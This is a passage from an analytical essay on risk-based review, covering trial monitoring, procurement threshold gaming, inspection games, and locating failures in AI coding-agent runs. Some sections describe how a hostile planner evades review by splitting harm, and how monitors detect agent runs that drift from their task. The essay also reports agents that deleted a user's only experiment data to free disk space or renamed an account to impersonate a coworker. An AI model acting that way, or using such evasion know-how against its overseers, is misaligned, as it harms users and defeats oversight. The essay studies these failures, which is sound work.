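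These experiments are too small to detect rare harms. If poor monitoring led to one additional death per thousand patients, fewer than one such death would be expected among the 863 patients whom ADAMON audited under risk-adapted monitoring. The experiments can show that targeted checking leaves about as many ordinary problems as full checking, but not that it prevents rare disasters equally well.

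### The 2025 guideline

Drug regulators and companies agree on common standards for trials through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), took its current form in 2025 and directs sponsors to identify *critical-to-quality factors* before a trial starts. These are the attributes of a trial that are fundamental to the protection of participants, the reliability and interpretability of the results, and the decisions people base on those results. This definition ranks attributes by consequence, so one can be critical even if staff rarely get it wrong.

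Sponsors can then concentrate their monitoring on these factors. IntuitionLabs's (2026) guide to the new rules quotes the guideline's call for "a proportionate and risk-based approach to quality management". Where relevant, sponsors should also set acceptable ranges in advance, for example for the share of patients whose main outcome is missing. Monitoring may combine visits with central checks. The US Food and Drug Administration had already told sponsors in 2013 that comparing every entry with the patient's file might bring little benefit.

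The trials support the guideline's premise that some data matter much more than others. In I-SPY COVID, monitors changed more than a thousand data fields without changing any of the trial's conclusions. A sponsor can also usually tell which data are critical, because the protocol specifies the trial's main outcome and who may take part.

There is weaker evidence that sponsors can tell where problems will occur. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts* (2026) gives the usual rationale for risk-based monitoring, that threats to a trial's validity are unevenly spread across sites, participants and types of data. That may well be true, but TEMPER's triggers were poor at finding the affected sites. The paper also argues that sponsors have paid too little attention to differences in how sites apply eligibility rules. The results of both OPTIMON and START suggest that eligibility problems are the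 ones lighter monitoring is most likely to miss.

Better central checks could make the choice of sites less important. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, says that central statistical monitoring has improved several measures of data quality. According to Klatte, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* suggests that central processes could in theory have detected or prevented 98% of the problems found during TEMPER's visits. If staff check consent and eligibility centrally before treatment starts, they can check every patient and stop mistakes before they do harm.

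## Public contracts: values set just below the review threshold

Many governments require open competition or closer scrutiny for contracts above a set value and allow simpler procedures below it. This is triage by consequence alone, with a contract's value as a proxy for the harm a bad contract could do. The officials who buy goods and services know the threshold and often estimate the contract's value themselves. They may also have more to gain from a wrong figure than hospital staff who misdate a consent form, who generally gain nothing by it and don't choose which errors the monitors will check.

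### Counting contracts below a threshold

In July 2006 the Czech Republic introduced thresholds below which public bodies could invite at least five firms of their own choosing to bid, instead of opening the competition to everyone. The procedure depended on the value officials estimated beforehand, not the final price. Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, studied more than 45,000 Czech purchases from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion in total.

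Palguta and Pertold sorted the estimates into bands of 250,000 koruna (about $12,500) and counted the contracts in each. If officials had ignored the threshold, the counts should have changed smoothly from one band to the next. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold, and used it to predict how many contracts those bands would otherwise have contained.

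| Three bands just below the threshold | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts the curve predicts | 186 | 497 | 424 |
| Contracts above that number | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| Actual number relative to prediction | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |

A smooth curve can mislead if officials like certain round numbers, so the analysis also compared the number of contracts in each value band before and after the reform. In the band just below the threshold, the number rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The construction cluster also stayed at the threshold for years while building costs changed, which suggests that demand for projects of a particular size didn't cause it.

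A cluster doesn't prove that anyone did harm. Officials may prefer a quicker procedure because it saves public money, saves them work, or lets them favour a friend. To look for favouritism, Palguta and Pertold examined firms with untraceable owners, which Czech law then allowed. After the reform, the chance that such a firm won a construction contract just below the threshold roughly tripled, an increase of about three percentage points. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), the published version of the study, also reports a threefold increase. In the earlier version, these firms' final prices were about nine percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of traceable firms just below the threshold. The effects were smaller for services, and there were none for goods.

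Since the officials chose whom to invite, this is good evidence that some of them used the threshold to favour particular firms. But a difference of three percentage points across the roughly 770 construction contracts in those bands is only about 20 contracts. Most of the others went to firms with known owners, and the data don't show how many of those contracts were also favours.

### Did lighter review do harm?

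In the United States, lighter review seems to have improved some results. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below a threshold of $100,000, officials could ask firms for informal quotations. Above it, they usually had to write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals and negotiate with the best bidders, and losing firms could protest. The government raised the threshold to $150,000 in October 2010. For a year, contracts clustered just below both values, and then mainly below the new one.

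Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 generally had to go through the full procedure before the change but could avoid it afterwards. Compared with smaller contracts over the same period, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800, or 32%, and their delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. This may be because strict rules favour firms that are good at paperwork and stop officials from using what they know about suppliers.

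Carril then built a model to compare the cost of review with the waste it prevents. In the model, the full procedure costs the buyer and supplier a combined average of $12,800 per contract. Officials who act in the government's interest handle 82% of purchases. The possible waste grows with a contract's size but the cost of review doesn't, so review is worthwhile only above a certain value. Carril puts the best threshold at about $345,000 in 2019 dollars. That figure is uncertain, because the model was fitted to contracts worth between $50,000 and $200,000.

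The American and Czech results are compatible. Carril measured how the work went after the award, not whether officials had overpaid or favoured a friend, and the 82% is inferred largely from how well contracts turned out. The model also implies that the threshold should be lower where more officials act against the public interest. The Czech Republic may be such a place. Palguta and Pertold cite a 2011 ranking that put it 123rd of 142 countries on favouritism by officials.

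Later work suggests that a contract's size is a poor guide to whether it needs more competition. US defence agencies must use a central website to advertise contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) found that advertised contracts drew about 60% more bids and had 6% lower prices. However, they were also 7% more likely to exceed their budgets and 8% more likely to run late, mainly for services and other complex purchases. Carril and colleagues estimate that advertising nearly all simple purchases but few complex ones would save $104 million a year.

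### A threshold that moved by €1,000

Italian officials can award a contract for goods or services directly, without a competition, if the contract's value is below a threshold. The government raised this threshold from €75,000 to €139,000 in July 2021 and to €140,000 in July 2023. *Addensamento sottosoglia degli affidamenti diretti di servizi e forniture (2021-2024)*, a study by Italy's anti-corruption authority (ANAC), gives the number of contracts in each €1,000 band of value.

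| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | €139,000 | €139,000, then €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Contracts from €138,000 to €139,000 | 3,124 | 3,261 | 1,949 |
| Contracts from €139,000 to €140,000 | 923 | 3,754 | 6,149 |
| Number expected in each band without a threshold | about 280 | about 420 | about 530 |

Contract values also cluster at round numbers. In 2021, more contracts fell between €70,000 and €71,000 than in the band just below the €75,000 threshold. But a preference for round numbers wouldn't explain a peak just below €139,000, or why the peak moved when the law changed.

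ANAC cautions that these counts don't prove officials acted strategically. The clustering was strongest for services whose cost is hard to judge, such as engineering, legal advice and software, and weaker for medical equipment and drugs. This pattern could reflect favouritism, but officials could also easily have adjusted honest estimates to avoid paperwork.

ANAC's president, Busìa, is more worried. *Relazione annuale 2025* (Busìa, 2026) reports that purchases between €135,000 and €140,000 rose from 1,549 in 2021 to 13,879 in 2025, and warns that direct awards often involve waste and artificial splitting. The comparison exaggerates the change in behaviour, since officials had no reason to keep purchases just below €140,000 in early 2021, when the threshold was €75,000. There is also some evidence of a cost to taxpayers. ANAC's *Più affidamenti diretti, meno ribassi* (2024) estimates that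 Italy missed €350 million in savings between 2021 and 2023, as direct awards increased and discounts shrank.

### Lowering a value or splitting a contract

Officials can get below a threshold by lowering a contract's value or by splitting it into several contracts. Cutting a purchase from $110,000 to $99,000 also reduces the amount at risk. Splitting it into two contracts of $55,000 leaves the full $110,000 at risk, and neither contract gets the closer review.

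Carril found little sign of splitting in the United States. The clusters looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once in a year, and among those that had bought a given product only once. If splitting had caused the clusters, raising the threshold should have reduced the number of contracts, because officials would have had less need to split them. Instead, the number rose by about 4,000 a year.

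In Colombia, how officials stay below a threshold seems to depend on its size. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied a system with two thresholds, each of which leads to a more complex type of auction. Officials mostly lowered contract values at the smaller threshold but seem to have relied more on splitting contracts at the larger one. Ivars and Olave Cruz explain that every extra contract requires another auction, which is worth the trouble only if the pieces are large.

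They found almost no harm around the smaller threshold. The number of bids and the share of repeat winners didn't change, and officials paid less. But Colombian officials have to hold an auction even for small purchases, so staying below the threshold doesn't let them pick the winner the way Czech officials could.

### Inspection games

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as an *inspection game*, in which one player decides where to break the rules and the other decides where to check. Suppose a planner can put one flaw in either of two steps, and it would do 10 units of harm in the first or 1 in the second. The reviewer has time to check only one step but will certainly find a flaw there. If the reviewer checks the flawed step, no harm gets through. Otherwise, the flaw does its full 10 units or 1 unit of harm.

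| | Reviewer checks the larger step | Reviewer checks the smaller step |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the larger step | 0 | 10 |
| Flaw in the smaller step | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer who follows the ranking always checks the larger step. A planner who knows this puts the flaw in the smaller step, and the loss is 1.

Now suppose the reviewer checks the larger step with probability p and the smaller one otherwise. The planner may know p but can't predict any particular check. A flaw in the larger step then does an expected harm of 10(1 − p), and a flaw in the smaller step does p. The reviewer limits the worst case by making the two equal:

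10(1 − p) = p, so p = 10/11

The expected loss is then 10/11, or about 0.91, wherever the planner puts the flaw. That is only 9% less than before, and the reviewer now might lose 10. A reviewer who could never accept a loss of 10, such as the loss of a spacecraft, should keep checking the larger step every time.

The ranking does much worse if the planner can use many small steps. If 100 small steps can each carry a harm of 1, a reviewer who always checks the large step misses a total harm of 100, ten times what a flaw in the large step would cause. Choosing a step at random hardly helps a reviewer who has only one check, because finding one of the 100 flaws still leaves 99. A planner who can split the harm into small enough pieces can therefore evade any threshold that applies to single steps.

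Koopman's rule gives more effort to steps where flaws are likely, but a hostile planner can also make past flaw rates misleading by moving a flaw to a step with a clean record. Against such a planner, the reviewer should weight steps by harm alone. If the reviewer can divide effort finely, the best division makes harm times miss rate equal for all checked steps, so the planner gains nothing by choosing one over another.

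### Random checks and thresholds on totals

Random checks work much better if finding one flaw leads the reviewer to check everything else. Suppose a plan has 1,000 small steps, 100 of which have a flaw that does 1 unit of harm, and the reviewer checks 30 at random. If the reviewer corrects only the flaws in that sample, about 97 units of harm remain. But the sample has a 96% chance of containing at least one flaw, so if finding one leads to a full review, the expected harm falls to about 4 units.

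A planner who expected this would use fewer flaws. The most harmful choice would be about 32 flaws, with an expected harm of 12 units. The reviewer would still be far better off than with no random checks. Making a planner spread harm across many steps gives the reviewer this advantage, as Buhl and colleagues argued about sabotage that takes many separate bad actions.

Random checks can also deter people if the penalty is large. An official who would gain €5,000 by favouring a firm, but lose €100,000 if caught, has reason to stop once the chance of getting caught reaches about 5%. Few checking bodies have enough staff to make the chance even that high. Busìa reports that ANAC opened just over 600 ordinary investigations in 2025. If all of them had been into purchases between €135,000 and €140,000, they would have covered about 4% of those purchases.

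The other remedy is to apply the threshold to totals. US rules forbid officials from splitting a purchase worth more than the threshold just to use the simpler procedure, and Czech officials had to estimate the value of a whole project rather than each contract. In the example with 100 small steps, suppose the reviewer checks all of them whenever their combined possible harm exceeds 10 units. The planner can then do at most 10 units of harm without triggering the check.

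This works only if the reviewer adds up the right steps. If the reviewer keeps a separate total for each supplier, a planner with ten suppliers can again do 100 units of harm. The limit on added risk at nuclear plants, where small risks accumulate by accident, avoids this problem because it covers the whole plant. A threshold on totals also doesn't stop officials from understating the total, which is why the Czech rule on whole projects couldn't prevent the clusters. For large thresholds, Ivars and Olave Cruz suggest making each simple auction more costly to run, to make splitting less attractive. That would also burden officials who have honest reasons for making several small purchases.

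### When the flaws are honest mistakes

None of this applies if the planner can't move the harm or doesn't want to. A Shuttle engineer couldn't transfer a leak from an O-ring to an item that nobody was checking. Boeing had a commercial interest in drawing little attention to MCAS, but a lower rating would have reduced scrutiny of the hazard without moving it.

Unpredictable checks can increase the expected loss from honest mistakes. In the two-step example, if a mistake is equally likely in either step, always checking the larger step leaves an expected loss of 0.5, while checking it with probability 10/11 leaves 0.91. When some planners are honest and others hostile, the random strategy does better only if more than about four in five are hostile.

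When harm can be split across steps, far fewer hostile planners are enough to change which steps a reviewer should check. If one planner in a hundred spreads flaws across 100 small steps, a reviewer who checks only the large step loses an average of 1 unit per plan to those flaws, twice the loss from honest mistakes.

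## AI agents: where failed runs were lost

Reviewers can rank contracts by value, but an AI agent's steps have no comparable number. An agent that repairs a program issues commands and reads the results, and most of its steps only open or search files. It is hard to tell from the transcript which steps mattered. Unlike a refinery or a hospital, though, software can be restored to its state at any step, so researchers can let the agent continue from there many times and count how often it succeeds.

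### Restarting a run from the middle

Earlier work chose the important steps by reading the runs. *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to pick out at most 30% of the steps in expert runs, such as steps where the expert made a plan or noticed a key fact. An agent trained on only those steps scored 38% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 36% for one trained on every step, so the selection had some value. But nobody measured whether the chosen steps had changed the chance of success.

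In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured directly where failed runs were lost by restarting the agent from intermediate steps. An agent's choices are partly random, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in 12 of 32 restarts from the same step, its chance of success from that step is about 38%.

The *value drop* at a step is how much this chance falls from just before the step to just after it. The chance is zero at the end of a failed run, so the drops add up to the chance the agent had at the start. The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop. The *point of no return* is the earliest step from which the researchers can be 95% confident that the chance stays at or below 15%. A failure is a *cliff* if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* otherwise.

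Two invented runs of six steps illustrate the difference, if we take the chances as known exactly.

| Chance of success | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After step 1 | 60% | 50% |
| After step 2 | 55% | 40% |
| After step 3 | 10% | 25% |
| After step 4 | 5% | 12% |
| After step 5 | 0% | 5% |
| After step 6 | 0% | 0% |

Step 3 is decisive in both runs. In run A, it accounts for 45 of the 60 points lost, so the failure is a cliff, and step 3 is also the point of no return. In run B, it accounts for only 15 points, so the failure is erosion, and the point of no return comes at step 4. Undoing step 3 would return the agent to a 55% chance of success in run A but only 40% in run B, where two earlier steps had already lowered the chance.

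The restarts are informative only if they begin from the right state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) warns that earlier experiments gave a model its own partial text again and assumed that this restored its state exactly. Shen and colleagues also gave the agent its earlier messages as text, but they rebuilt the software around it by repeating every recorded command. They dropped 24 of 94 runs because an output or a changed file differed from the record. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a related method that restores a state, makes the agent take a different action, and compares the outcome with the original.

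### Forty-seven failed repairs

The tasks were 150 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. The main agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It tried each task eight times, with at most 100 steps per attempt, and succeeded 68% of the time. It solved 77 tasks every time, so those had no failed runs, and it never solved 28 others, whose failed runs are of little use for finding where a run was lost. Shen and colleagues so took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. They measured 47 of these runs, which took 15,576 restarts, or about 331 per run.

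Of the 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the program. File reads made up 81% of decisive steps, compared with 75% of all steps, while edits made up 6% of decisive steps. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

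One of the cliffs concerned a spacing error in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. After the agent had read the relevant code at step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts. At step 6 it searched for a different part of the library because it believed the spacing was handled there, and from then on it succeeded in none of 32. The agent failed because it had settled on this wrong explanation; the search itself was harmless, and the agent didn't edit a file until step 23.

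Erosion could also begin with a wrong idea. While repairing the algebra library SymPy, the agent formed a mistaken theory at step 7 and pursued it for about twenty steps. Its chance of success fell gradually from about 75%, presumably because it could still have abandoned the theory.

The share of failures attributed to erosion may be somewhat too high. Each restart had only the steps remaining from the original 100, so the chance of success could fall because the agent was running out of steps. If we leave out the 18 failed runs that had used all 100 steps, 12 of the remaining 29 failures were cliffs. When Shen and colleagues tried the method on simulated runs, it also misclassified some cliffs as erosion, but hardly ever the reverse. Allowing for both problems, erosion probably accounts for half to two thirds of the failures.

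The step limit also affects how late the decisive step comes. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on ten runs and gave every restart the full 100 steps, the decisive step came later in four of them.

### What the judges marked

To find the cause of a failure, developers usually have a person or an AI model read the transcript. Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the 47 transcripts, along with ten from successful runs, and asked each model to identify the first mistake in every run, if any. A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

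| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs labelled | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 30 |
| Named the decisive step | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Named an earlier step | 23 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Named a later step | 20 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Found no mistake | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 7 |
| Found a mistake in a successful run | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

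The four AI judges named the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. That comparison is harsh, because the restart method can't locate the step reliably either. In simulated repeats, it found the same step only 28% of the time. The two newest judges named a step within three steps of the decisive one in 32% of runs, compared with about 9% for a random guess in a run of 75 steps, the median length.

A better test doesn't require anyone to know the decisive step. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent at least 16 times just before and just after each of 95 steps that the judges had labelled. The measured success rate did not fall at 64 of them (67%), and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four. With 16 restarts, a true fall from 50% to 40% would go undetected about a third of the time, so some of the 64 labels may mark small losses. Some of the apparent falls at the other 31 steps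 may also be due to chance.

Part of the mismatch comes from the judges' instructions, which used the definition of error in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). That definition covers thoughts and actions that commit the agent to something but excludes passive reading, and most of the decisive steps were reads. A wrong idea in the agent's reasoning does count, though, so a judge could have chosen step 6 of the Matplotlib run. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its theory in full, and o3 chose step 49, where a test passed.

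The human annotator was much better than the newest AI judges at not flagging errors in successful runs, but not much better at finding the step where a failed run was lost. Ten of the annotator's 23 labels came after the point of no return. Restarts tested ten of the labelled steps, and the chance of success didn't fall at five of them.

Shen and colleagues also asked what an operator would gain by abandoning a run at the labelled step and starting again. Without restarts, a run on these tasks had a 44% chance of success. Restarting at a point chosen from the measured chances would raise this to 57%, while restarting at the judges' labels would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

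This comparison favours the measured chances more than it should. On the failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label gave a 32% chance of success, slightly better than the 29% from the measured restart points. The label did worse overall because GPT-6.1 Sol also found mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs, and restarting those would discard successes. Shen and colleagues assumed that an operator using the measured chances would never restart a run that was going to succeed, but they couldn't check this because they had measured only failed runs.

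In a direct test of restarting, 240 fresh attempts for the 30 runs with a measured restart point succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But in 13 of those runs, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. In the other 17, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing, so abandoning a failing run early appears to help.

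### A second agent

The researchers repeated the work with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its attempts. Of its 60 failed runs, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosion, and the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through the run. The judges named that step in 14 of 240 answers. At 63% of the labelled steps the researchers tested, the chance of success didn't fall.

The timing of the decisive step is less reliable for this agent. The agent used up its remaining steps in 58% of the restarts, above the 35% that Shen and colleagues had set as acceptable. When they gave it the full 100 steps after each restart, the decisive step moved later in all ten runs they checked. They therefore use the second agent mainly to confirm the results about labels.

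They also acknowledge that both agents come from one model family and used the same supporting software on one set of tasks. The four judges all came from one company. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, labelled the same 40 runs as the human annotator and named the decisive step in one of them. Only one person annotated the runs, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

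### Defining a decisive error by judgment

Other researchers define a decisive error by what a correction would have achieved. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned failure into success. *ReCast* (2026) defines it by rerunning the task from the corrected step. In *DeFA* (2026), an AI judge predicts the result of a hypothetical correction without rerunning the task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a looser definition, the earliest step at which the error responsible for the failure enters the run.

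Which step is blamed for a failure depends on what counts as a correct replacement. If an expert programmer could replace any single step, they could always put the complete repair in the first one, and every failure would trace back to step 1. Somebody therefore has to judge which steps were mistakes. The restart method avoids this judgment by comparing the agent with its own usual behaviour. But a step that is decisive for one agent may be harmless for a better one, and it need not be a mistake, since opening a misleading file can be sensible.

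People find it difficult to judge which step was decisive in a failed run. Experts spent more than 30 hours labelling fewer than 200 failed runs for the Who&When benchmark, and according to Yu and colleagues they disagreed more than half the time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude read 88 of the same runs and trace each failure to its origin. In 37 of them, the origin Claude found came before the step the experts had marked as decisive.

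Wang and colleagues also found a cause of failure that the experts had no way to record in their labels. In 26 of the benchmark's 58 hand-built runs, a content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts mostly blamed a different agent.

Newer benchmarks are larger. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, in which the labelled root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has 486 labelled failures from customer service and software tasks, and *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,243 from agents that search the web. Each paper also presents a new method for finding the labelled step.

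| Failed runs | Best existing method, exact step | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: several kinds of task | 13% | 24% |
| Qi and colleagues: customer service, 29 steps on average | 53% | 53% |
| Qi and colleagues: software, 120 steps on average | 17% | 24% |
| Liang and colleagues: web search, 73 messages on average | 39% | 45% |

These percentages measure agreement with human labels, which may not mark the step where the run was lost. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a small model, GPT-6 Luna, agreed most with the other judges' labels but ranked fourth among the methods by how much of the actual loss lay close to the step it chose.

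The labelled step is much harder to find in longer runs. Qi and colleagues found that existing methods identified it in 35% to 50% of the short runs but in fewer than 15% of the longest ones. Their own method stayed above 20%. Longer runs contain more mistakes to choose from. The team counted 7.6 mistakes per run in a sample of 50 failed runs, and the agents had later repaired 62% of the noncritical ones.

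Judges have trouble explaining long runs. If they also have trouble finding flaws in them, the miss rate rises with length and reliability falls faster than the decay formula predicts. But the difficulty may not carry over, because a reviewer who only needs to catch a flaw doesn't have to work out which of eight mistakes caused the failure.

The benchmarks also differ on when runs go wrong. Liang and colleagues place 46% of critical errors in the final third of a run, and Qi and colleagues often find them in the middle or later, whereas Shen and colleagues find that runs are lost early. The tasks partly explain this, since a search agent gathers evidence for a long time before committing to an answer. The definitions probably matter too, because a reader can point to the step where an agent acts on a wrong idea, but the chance of success may have fallen earlier, when the agent formed that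 idea.

An inexact label of where a run failed can still be useful. Qi and colleagues had an AI judge diagnose failed runs and gave the diagnosis to the agent before it retried the same tasks. The average success rate rose from 78% to 89%. But a simple request to find the critical error and write advice raised it to 87%, so locating the error more accurately added less than two percentage points.

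### When every step looks reasonable

Some runs depart from their task without containing a step that looks wrong. An agent asked to correct one setting might go on to review the whole configuration, with a plausible reason for opening each file. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether signals from single steps could expose such runs. Given one run that departed from its task and one ordinary run, the best single-step signal would identify the departing run 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores from a model that judged complete runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence would do so 97% to 99% of the time.

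The researchers constructed these departures deliberately, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to real work. The monitor also had to compare the whole run with what the user had asked for. In a related test, a monitor that read complete records but looked for general safety problems instead missed nearly all of the subtler departures.

A reviewer who ranks steps one at a time has no reason to flag any step in a run like this, as in Christiano's world of many tiny changes. So besides reviewing a few steps closely, the reviewer needs to check the whole run against the original request, and that check takes longer for longer runs.

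### What a reviewer could rank by

In many of these failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so a reviewer who corrected only the worst step would have left the agent with a reduced chance of success. The losses were still far from evenly spread. In the median run, the largest drop accounted for 39% of the loss, even though there were about 75 steps. The 80/20 rule would give the top step about 55%. The true figure may be lower than 39%, because Shen and colleagues couldn't always separate neighbouring steps.

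Recognising the important step is harder. A reviewer who checked only edits, since changes are the natural place to look first, would have seen about 6% of the decisive steps. Checking all the reads instead would have covered 81% of them, but it would have meant reviewing 75% of the run, which is little better than choosing steps at random. The type of action hardly distinguishes decisive steps from others, so a reviewer would have to look at what the agent had concluded from its reading.

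Although the wrong idea often forms before the first edit, a reviewer may still be able to see it in that edit and stop the repair. In these 47 runs the first edit came at a median of step 34, which left most of the 100 steps for another attempt. A reviewer could also ask the agent to explain its diagnosis before it edits anything. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the agents' error in 72% of the failed runs they studied, and in 88% of those cases no agent had acted on it. A reviewer who compared the diagnosis with the evidence might catch many such errors, but neither study tested this.

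### Failed tasks and harmful actions

Shen and colleagues measured the chance that a repair passes its tests. This measure treats every failure the same, although a failed repair that nobody installs may do no harm beyond wasting time. The value drop therefore shows how much a step contributed to failing the task, which differs from consequence as triage uses the term.

A step can raise an agent's chance of success and still do serious harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the run counted as solved. Clearing the directory destroyed weeks of work, but a restart experiment would probably have shown the chance of success rising at that step.

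An action's visible consequences are a better guide to this kind of harm. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to get an address from a coworker named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who checked just those two would have seen both mistakes. Rules that require a person to approve certain actions depend on ranking actions by consequence in this way.

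The restart results also come too late to guide a review. The researchers needed a finished run, automatic tests and hundreds of restarts to measure each failure. A schedule with about half as many restarts identified the decisive step in only 16% of simulated repeats. The researchers also measured only failed runs, so they couldn't say how often a similar step, such as a search in the wrong part of a library, occurs in successful ones. If such steps are common there too, a reviewer who flagged them all would mostly interrupt work that was going well.

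## Choosing which code changes and agent actions a person sees

A reviewer can't restart a run hundreds of times to find its important steps, so a useful ranking has to rely on what is visible beforehand. Large software companies are well placed to build such a ranking because they release thousands of changes a week and, when a service breaks, their engineers trace the failure to the change that triggered it. They can use these records to train a model to recognise risky changes before release.

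### Scoring code changes at Meta

Meta began ranking changes because of *code freezes*. At busy times, such as the holiday shopping season, it used to stop engineers from changing large parts of its software. This prevented outages but delayed useful work. To let safer changes through, managers asked an expert in each area to name the folders where changes were most dangerous.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked the experts' choices against past outages. The experts' folder rule would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. Holding back the same number at random would have caught 27.3%, so the experts' knowledge added only about 11 percentage points. A statistical model that scored files would have caught 56%, and one that scored each change would have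 caught 60.8%. The experts' rule was imprecise because it applied to whole folders, so it also stopped changes that only edited a comment.

The model that scored changes developed into the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a change). *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of it. The version then in use was a regression on about a dozen measurements, including the number of files in the change, the author's experience, and whether earlier changes to the same files had caused outages. The best new version was a language model that read the change, its title and the author's test plan.

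The researchers drew their training data from 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused severe outages. Experts at Meta investigate every severe outage and record its trigger, so these labels are more reliable than those in most research, which uses later repairs to infer which change caused the problem. But the record gets harder to interpret once the score is in use, because a flagged change that a reviewer repairs causes no outage, and a model trained on the new data may treat similar changes as safe.

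Past precautions distort the data too. Mockus and colleagues found more outages among changes that had more reviewers or touched better-tested code, probably because engineers already took extra care with dangerous code. The researchers didn't want to deploy a model that seemed to imply that engineers should test less, so they looked for other measurements that predicted outages about as well.

### How to read the results

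Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused outages. The table shows the share of those 305 that each method would have held back.

| Changes held back | Random choice | Regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 89% |

A ranking can beat random choice only if some changes are much more dangerous than others and the model can identify them. Otherwise, holding back 10% of changes would catch about 10% of the outages. Good results are therefore evidence that both conditions hold, but poor results don't show which one failed.

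At Meta, the problem was recognizing which changes would cause outages. Only 0.17% did, so a perfect ranking would have caught them all by holding back one change in 600. No model could come close to that, because the same kind of change may be harmless one day and cause an outage the next. Among the 10% of changes that the language model ranked riskiest, about one in 140 caused an outage, and the half it ranked safest still contained about 35 that did.

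If reviewers check the half of 1,000 changes that the model flags as riskiest, and find and fix every flaw in them, the batch has an 82% chance of causing no outage. That chance is 38% if they check only the riskiest tenth and 19% if they check nothing. For 10,000 changes, it is only 14% even if they check the riskiest half. Each unflagged change carries a small risk, and these risks add up as they did in the two-class model.

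The ranking is still useful for dividing effort. A change in the top 5% was about 23 times as likely to cause an outage as one in the bottom half. Under Koopman's rule, a reviewer who checks both would spend about three more units of effort on the riskier one. The score predicts whether a severe outage will happen, not how much damage it will do, so it ranks mainly by probability. NASA's Critical Items List had the opposite limitation because it ranked items mainly by how severe a failure would be.

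These results are from 2023, and Meta has kept developing the score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains how the score works with an example, not a measured result, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports much better figures from Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes cause incidents. On data from 2024, a model flagged 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. The 93% figure depends on how common harmful changes were in the test data. If they made up half of it, only about 40% of the changes the model flagged would be harmful at the usual rate of 5%. Whatever the makeup of the test data, roughly one in 90 of the changes it cleared at that rate would cause an incident. That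 risk matters during live events, when the company currently blocks every change. Prime Video had not yet tested the model during such events.

### Fewer freezes and less review

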